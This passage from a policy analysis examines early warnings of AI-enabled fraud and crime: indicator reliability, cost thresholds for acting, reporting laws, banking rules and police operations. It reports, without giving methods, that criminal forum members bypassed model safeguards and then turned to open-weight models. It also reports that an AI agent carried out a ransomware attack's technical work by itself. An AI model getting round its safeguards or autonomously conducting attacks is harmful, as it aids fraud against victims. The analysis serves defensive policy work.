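Early cases were the only sign that came first all three times, but they were hard to see. The early cases of business email compromise were mixed in with other complaints until FBI analysts went back and grouped them. In 2019, an American forecaster could have learned about pig-butchering scams only from Chinese sources. Reading the text of complaints for repeated stories and following police reports in several languages might give more warning than watching tool sales.

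FinCEN (2026) keeps a public list of the dates of its requests to banks, but those dates would have given no warning. Banks may have reported the crimes earlier, but outsiders can't search their reports. APG's new public database is easier to use for this kind of test because it contains more than 10,000 case studies of financial crime from over 20 years. Account bans, deepfake reports and TRM Labs' index can't be tested this way because they didn't exist when the older crimes began to grow.

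The test also overstates how reliable the signs are, because it includes only crimes that spread. Browser mining and website extortion would also have shown these signs, but neither grew as ransomware did.

### The false-alarm problem

In a hypothetical set of 100 new techniques, 10 eventually become widespread. An indicator flags 8 of those 10 and 18 of the 90 that stall.

| | Became widespread | Stalled | Total |
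|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| No alarm | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The indicator catches 8 of the 10 techniques that spread (80%) but also flags 18 of the 90 that don't (20%), so only 8 of its 26 alarms, or 31%, are right. It is still useful, because a technique has a 31% chance of spreading if the indicator flags it and a 3% chance if it doesn't, compared with 10% overall.

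The share of alarms that are right depends heavily on the base rate. With the same indicator, 63% of alarms would be right if 30 techniques in 100 spread, but only about 8% if 2 in 100 did. Since nobody knows the true proportion for crime, two careful analysts could see the same alarm and reach very different probabilities that the technique will spread.

Combining indicators helps if they are independent, meaning that a false alarm from one doesn't make a false alarm from another more likely. If a second indicator is as accurate as the first, an average of 6.4 of the 10 dangerous techniques and 3.6 of the 90 others will trigger both, so an alarm from both is right 64% of the time. With a third such indicator, an alarm from all three is right 88% of the time.

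Requiring two alarms before acting misses 3.6 of the 10 dangerous techniques, and requiring three misses almost half. Acting when either of two indicators gives an alarm would catch 9.6 of the 10, but only 23% of the alarms would be right. A forecaster can publish both levels, with one alarm as a reason to look closer and two as a warning.

Waiting for a second sign also delays the warning. If adverts for a tool appear 12 months before the harm and bank reports appear 3 months before it, anyone who waits for both has 3 months to prepare.

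In practice, indicators are seldom independent. Two firms that monitor the same forum may both react to the same dishonest advert. If the second firm flags 7 of the 8 dangerous techniques that the first flagged, but also 12 of its 18 false alarms, only 37% of the techniques flagged by both are dangerous, hardly better than the first firm's 31% alone. TRM Labs' index uses Anthropic's published cases and refers to FinCEN's deepfake alert, so a rise in the index doesn't confirm either of them. Adverts, developers' fraud bans and bank reports make a better combination because they come from different people watching different parts of the crime.

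### When offenders move out of sight

In May 2021, after the attack on Colonial Pipeline, the forums XSS and Exploit banned ransomware adverts. A count of adverts on those forums would have collapsed, but attacks in the four countries covered by the Australian study rose by 55% that year. Some of the advertising moved to RAMP, a new forum that vetted its members.

Account bans can also fall when offenders switch to open-weight models on their own computers. Forum discussion of a technique can fade because the technique works. In the Cambridge archive, discussion of using AI to write articles in bulk peaked early and then declined. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* suggests that members had found methods that worked and no longer needed to ask. Before treating a fall as good news, forecasters can check whether the same sellers are still trading elsewhere and whether other topics on the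 forum declined at the same time.

Offenders can hide their conversations from police, but they still have to contact victims. Security firms therefore set up decoy mailboxes and phone numbers that belong to nobody, so almost any message sent to them is unwanted. Tracking the share of decoy calls that use an AI-generated voice would show a change in offenders' methods even if every seller of criminal AI tools had moved to private channels.

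Decoys rarely attract calls impersonating a particular company's chief executive, because offenders choose those targets individually. Bank reports of accounts opened with fake faces are harder for these offenders to avoid, but the reports miss any fakes that fool the bank.

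## Using warnings to govern AI misuse

Adverts, account bans and bank reports give only a probability that a technique will spread, so someone has to decide whether it is high enough to justify spending money.

### When early action pays

Suppose a country could spend $1 million preparing for a new fraud technique, for example by training bank staff and opening a hotline. If the technique spreads, it will cost the country $20 million, and early action would prevent a quarter of that. Acting pays on average if

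p × s × L > C

where p is the probability that the technique spreads, s is the share of the loss that early action prevents, L is the loss and C is the cost of acting. Here s × L is $5 million, so the country should act when p is above 20%.

An alarm from the hypothetical indicator that flagged 26 of 100 techniques puts the probability at 31%. Acting on an alarm at that level passes this test because the expected saving is $1.55 million. A country that knows only the 10% base rate would save $0.5 million on average by acting, so it should hold off.

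The table applies the rule to all 100 techniques, of which 10 spread. If the country waits for a second, independent indicator that is equally accurate, it acts on only 10 techniques, of which 6.4 are dangerous on average.

| Policy | Spending ($ million) | Savings ($ million) | Net result ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on every technique | 100 | 50 | −50 |
| Act on one alarm | 26 | 40 | +14 |
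| Wait for two alarms, action still prevents 25% | 10 | 32 | +22 |
| Wait for two alarms, action prevents only 15% | 10 | 19 | +9 |

Waiting for a second alarm is better than acting on the first if the delay does no harm, but worse if acting late would prevent less than about 19% of the loss.

The threshold also depends on an uncertain loss estimate. *Strengthening the Global Fight Against Fraud and Scams* (Kight and Jagueneau, 2026) repeats an estimate that scams cost over $1 trillion worldwide in 2024, while Help Net Security's headline figure was $442 billion. If the loss in the example were $10 million instead of $20 million, the threshold would be 40% and the 31% alarm would fall below it.

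Cheap steps are easier to justify. If a $50,000 circular to finance departments would prevent 5% of a $20 million loss, it would be worth sending whenever the probability of that loss was above 5%.

The rule works for a whole country, but the organisation that pays may not be the one that benefits. If a bank spends the $1 million but receives only a tenth of the savings, it gets back at most $0.5 million, so it has no reason to act, however high the probability.

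### Who can act on which warning

| Warning | Who can act | Possible action | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model gains a useful hacking skill in tests | AI developers, software companies | Limit access, repair software flaws | Open-weight models may catch up within months |
| Sellers advertise a new tool | Police, AI developers | Buy and test it, close the accounts behind it | The product may be fake |
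| Scam centres recruit speakers of a language | Banks, phone companies and police where people speak it | Warn customers, watch for calls from abroad | Legitimate call centres recruit too |
| Banks report more accounts opened with fake faces | Banks and their regulators | Tighten identity checks | Genuine customers wait longer |
| First cases appear in a linked country or industry | Governments, trade associations | Train staff, agree how to stop payments | The first case may be doubtful |

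### Access and shared intelligence

An AI developer can respond to a worrying test result by limiting who can use the model. In November 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Anyone can buy Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. Defenders can then use the model's cybersecurity skills to look for flaws before offenders have an unmonitored model that can do the same.

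A developer can also close an offender's accounts, but the offender may move to a competitor. If the two companies shared intelligence, the competitor could recognise the offender. *Google has signed the Industry Accord Against Online Scams and Fraud* (Courington, 2026) lists the eleven companies that signed the accord on 16 March 2026. They include Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI, which all develop AI models, and also Target and Levi Strauss. The list has no banks or phone companies, and it doesn't include Anthropic, which has published several of the best-documented cases of misuse.

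The Wilson Center's *A Turning Point in Vienna* notes that the accord is voluntary. A separate partnership that governments signed at the same summit includes the International Banking Federation, according to the UK government's *Global taskforce launched to hunt down overseas scammers* (2026). The federation's involvement makes the partnership better placed than the accord to connect a scammer's chatbot account with the bank account that receives the money. Both agreements are promises to share information, and neither gives forecasters a number to track.

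Competition law limits what rival developers can agree to do. In 2014 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Sharing a list of accounts that sent scam messages should be fairly safe on that reasoning, although privacy law may restrict it. Agreeing to withhold a voice model from the market or charge more for it would be much riskier because it restricts what customers can buy.

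### Do safeguards work?

The best evidence that safeguards hinder criminals comes from the Cambridge forum archive. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* found that forum members had early successes in bypassing safeguards, but by late 2024 were complaining that working methods were hard to find. Most methods lasted a few days or a week. Members then shared ways to bypass the safeguards of open-weight models. These methods keep working because nobody can update a copy of a model on someone else's computer. However, open-weight models were slower and usually less capable, and they needed expensive hardware.

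The study concludes that safeguards add enough cost and trouble to stop offenders from building lasting large-scale operations, even though individuals can get past them. Suppose a new way past them costs $100 a week. Someone who earns $300 a week from machine-written ebooks loses a third of their income, while a scam centre that takes in $50,000 a week loses 0.2%. The schemes on these forums mostly earn little per attempt, so safeguards should be most effective against them.

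Complaints show that offenders lost time, which is weaker evidence than a fall in crime. The researchers also acknowledge that closed groups may behave differently and that safeguards cannot deter motivated attackers. Their main advice to governments and companies is "don't panic".

Safeguards lose much of their value for a task once an open-weight model can do it well enough. This has probably already happened for scam messages. Open-weight models are some months behind at hacking, so safeguards there delay misuse, and the benefit depends on whether software companies use those months to fix flaws.

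### Do reporting laws cover criminal misuse?

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require AI developers to report serious incidents, but these laws do not cover most AI-enabled crime.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025 for new general-purpose models, with enforcement from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
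| Main harm that triggers a report | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental rights law | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Same as California |
| Deadline | 2–15 days under a voluntary code | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Would it cover a $25 million fraud using cloned faces? | Possibly | No | No |

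*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) mentions theft "by false pretense", which is fraud. But the AI model must have acted with "no meaningful human oversight", and the harm from a single incident must reach the $1 billion threshold. People ran the Arup fraud, and its $25 million is a fortieth of the threshold. The $129 million in the New York indictment is about an eighth of it and came from many separate thefts.

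The JadePuffer ransomware attack comes closer to being a reportable crime, because an AI agent did the technical work by itself, but it had no reliable way even to collect a ransom. The 2024 attack on Change Healthcare cost the company's owner more than $2 billion, but people carried it out. To be reportable, a crime would need to combine JadePuffer's autonomy with damage on the scale of the Change Healthcare attack. The law's other triggers concern stolen model weights, loss of control and models that deceive their developers.

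The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses the same definitions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* (2026). Developers' reports will go to an office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks. The office could compare them with what banks see, if it received any reports about fraud under the law.

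EU law is harder to interpret. The definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, which could cover a large theft, but DLA Piper (2025) notes that many of its terms are vague or undefined. The definition also requires an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system", and a voice model that clones a voice on request is working as intended.

The European Commission's draft guidance counts harm from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. But the guidance concerns Article 73 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, to report serious incidents. A scammer's chatbot isn't a high-risk system, so the guidance wouldn't cover fraud committed with it. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems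 to December 2027 and August 2028, so Article 73 will probably apply to little until then.

The duty that already applies covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Most voice-cloning tools almost certainly took far fewer. Developers of the larger models can follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which lists four risks to assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Criminal hacking falls under cyber offence, and mass scams might count as harmful manipulation.

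Under the code, a developer must look for incidents in its own records, news reports, research papers and incident databases. Its report on an incident must describe the harm, the chain of events and the model's role, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). These reports would identify the model and the safeguard that failed, details that press reports usually lack.

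The public will see little of these reports. California exempts them from its public records law and will publish an anonymised summary each year from January 2027, and New York will publish its own from 2028. A legislator who wanted early warning of fraud could require developers to publish quarterly counts of accounts banned for fraud, broken down by the language of the messages, whether or not anyone had lost $1 billion.

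The state laws may not last in their present form. In June 2026 two members of Congress published a draft bill that would freeze state AI laws for three years (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considers the bill the best federal framework yet proposed for the most advanced AI, but thinks it would do more harm than good because it would override state laws so broadly.

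### Banks and phone companies

Banks can act without knowing whether a caller's voice was real. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer if they reasonably suspect fraud. A three-day hold would have been long enough for the American home buyers who noticed after two days that they had wired $956,342 to offenders, but a day too short for the Singapore commodity firm that lost $42 million.

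Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether the name on a payment order matches the account holder's. The check stops an offender who gives a supplier's name with a stranger's account number, but it wouldn't have stopped Rimasauskas, who registered a company under the supplier's name.

Stricter checks on new bank accounts may do more than blocking calls, because accounts are the scarce resource. Suppose a gang can get two accounts a month and makes 200 calls, ten of them successful. If phone companies blocked half the calls, five would still succeed, enough to fill both accounts. If banks denied the gang one of the accounts, its takings would halve.

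Since October 2024, British rules have required the sending and receiving banks to share the cost of reimbursing most consumers tricked into making a bank transfer. This also gives the receiving bank a reason to help stop the fraud. Companies like Arup are too large to qualify, so the rules do little about the executive frauds that prosecutors describe in New York.

Since 2021, American phone companies have been introducing digital signatures that show whether a caller is entitled to use the number displayed, but not who is speaking. An offender who rents a genuine number and uses a cloned voice therefore passes the check. The signatures still help finance departments that accept payment instructions only from numbers on file, because those numbers become harder to fake.

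### Police operations

INTERPOL launched Operation Shadow Storm, a task force against scam centres, in March 2026 with UK Home Office funding. Its investigators are to pool intelligence on where offenders work and on their bank accounts, cryptocurrency wallets, phone numbers and social media profiles. Police in the countries concerned can then freeze the accounts and raid the centres together. The task force also covers the trafficking of workers. INTERPOL doesn't appear to have published any results yet.

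An earlier operation suggests the likely scale. Operation First Light ran in 97 countries and territories from 15 January to 30 April 2026, led to 5,811 arrests and intercepted $293 million, according to INTERPOL's *Over 5,800 arrests, USD 293 million intercepted in global fraud bust* (2026). At the rate UNODC estimated for 2025, scams would have taken $26–33 billion in that time from victims in East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand alone. Police worldwide intercepted the equivalent of about 1% of those losses.

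Shadow Storm will start in Southeast Asia, where raids have tended to push centres across the nearest border within months. A planned raid is therefore a warning for neighbouring countries, and the police know its date. If the task force told neighbouring governments in advance, those governments could watch for large new leases, sudden orders for satellite internet equipment and job adverts. A corrupt official in one of them could tip off the centre, so the task force might share the warning only on the day of the raid.

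### Countries and industries not yet hit

The cost rule also applies to places with no cases. With the invented hazard figures, a country that shares a language with an affected country and has links to four affected countries has a 27% chance of a first case within a year, which is above the 20% threshold. A country with neither has a 2% chance and should save its money. If one case is likely to lead to many more, the first country should act now.

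Whether to prepare also depends on the period the forecast covers. In the same model, law firms that handle property sales had an 18% chance over one year, just below the threshold, but a 33% chance over two years. If preparations last for two years, the firms' professional association should make them.

INTERPOL published guidelines in March 2026 on setting up a national anti-scam centre, an office where police, banks and phone companies handle reports together. A country could write the agreements between these organisations before it has many victims, since lawyers can take months to settle who may see whose data. It could add staff later, when the warnings get stronger. According to ICC's *Preventing online and ICT-enabled fraud globally* (2026), differences between national rules make it easier for fraud groups to operate across borders, which is a reason for countries to copy each other's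 agreements.

### Objections to acting on forecasts

A published forecast may advertise the technique it warns about, though hearing about a technique was not enough to make members of the Cambridge forums adopt it. They repeat press reports about cloned voices and fake video, but their talk of using these tools against companies remained largely speculative. Publicity can even hurt sellers. People claiming to have made a well-known criminal chatbot complained that media coverage was damaging them.

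Forecasters can also choose what to publish. They can warn finance departments that offenders may phone to confirm new bank details, and advise them to call back on a number already on file, without naming the best voice-cloning software or the banks that accept fake faces. They can tell a bank about its weakness first and publish the details once it has fixed the problem, as security researchers do with software flaws. Some risk remains, since offenders can infer from even a bare probability that others expect the technique to be profitable.

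False alarms may make people trust warnings less. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a history of false warnings. If bank staff who had heard too many warnings followed only half the advice, early action in the example would prevent an eighth of the loss instead of a quarter. The threshold would rise to 40%, so the alarm would no longer justify the cost.

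Crime warnings are also harder to trust because many come from companies that sell protection. Dupont and colleagues describe how the cybersecurity industry habitually uses fear, uncertainty and doubt to sell products. A government can distinguish its own warnings by giving the probability, citing the evidence and publishing how many past alarms were wrong. People who know that about seven in ten alarms are false have less reason to feel deceived by a false one. The government can also save its expensive requests for techniques that have triggered two alarms and respond to single alarms with cheap steps such as a circular.

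The third objection is that countries with poor statistics will get their warnings last, because a model fitted to published cases will underestimate crime there. Thirteen of the 49 African countries INTERPOL surveyed didn't reply, and they probably don't have the least fraud. Forecasters can partly avoid this problem by recording missing figures as unknown instead of zero, and by using signs that don't depend on local police, such as the number of accounts AI developers ban in each language, activity on decoy phone numbers and cases in linked countries. Ban counts are less useful for languages with few speakers online, because a developer may see too few messages to notice a change.

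The cost rule further disadvantages poor countries. If a technique would cost a country $2 million instead of $20 million, early action would save at most $0.5 million, so spending $1 million on it would not be justified even if the technique were certain to spread there. Yet the $2 million loss may wipe out more people's life savings. Ten such countries could share one training programme and one hotline for $100,000 each, which would bring the probability threshold back to 20%.
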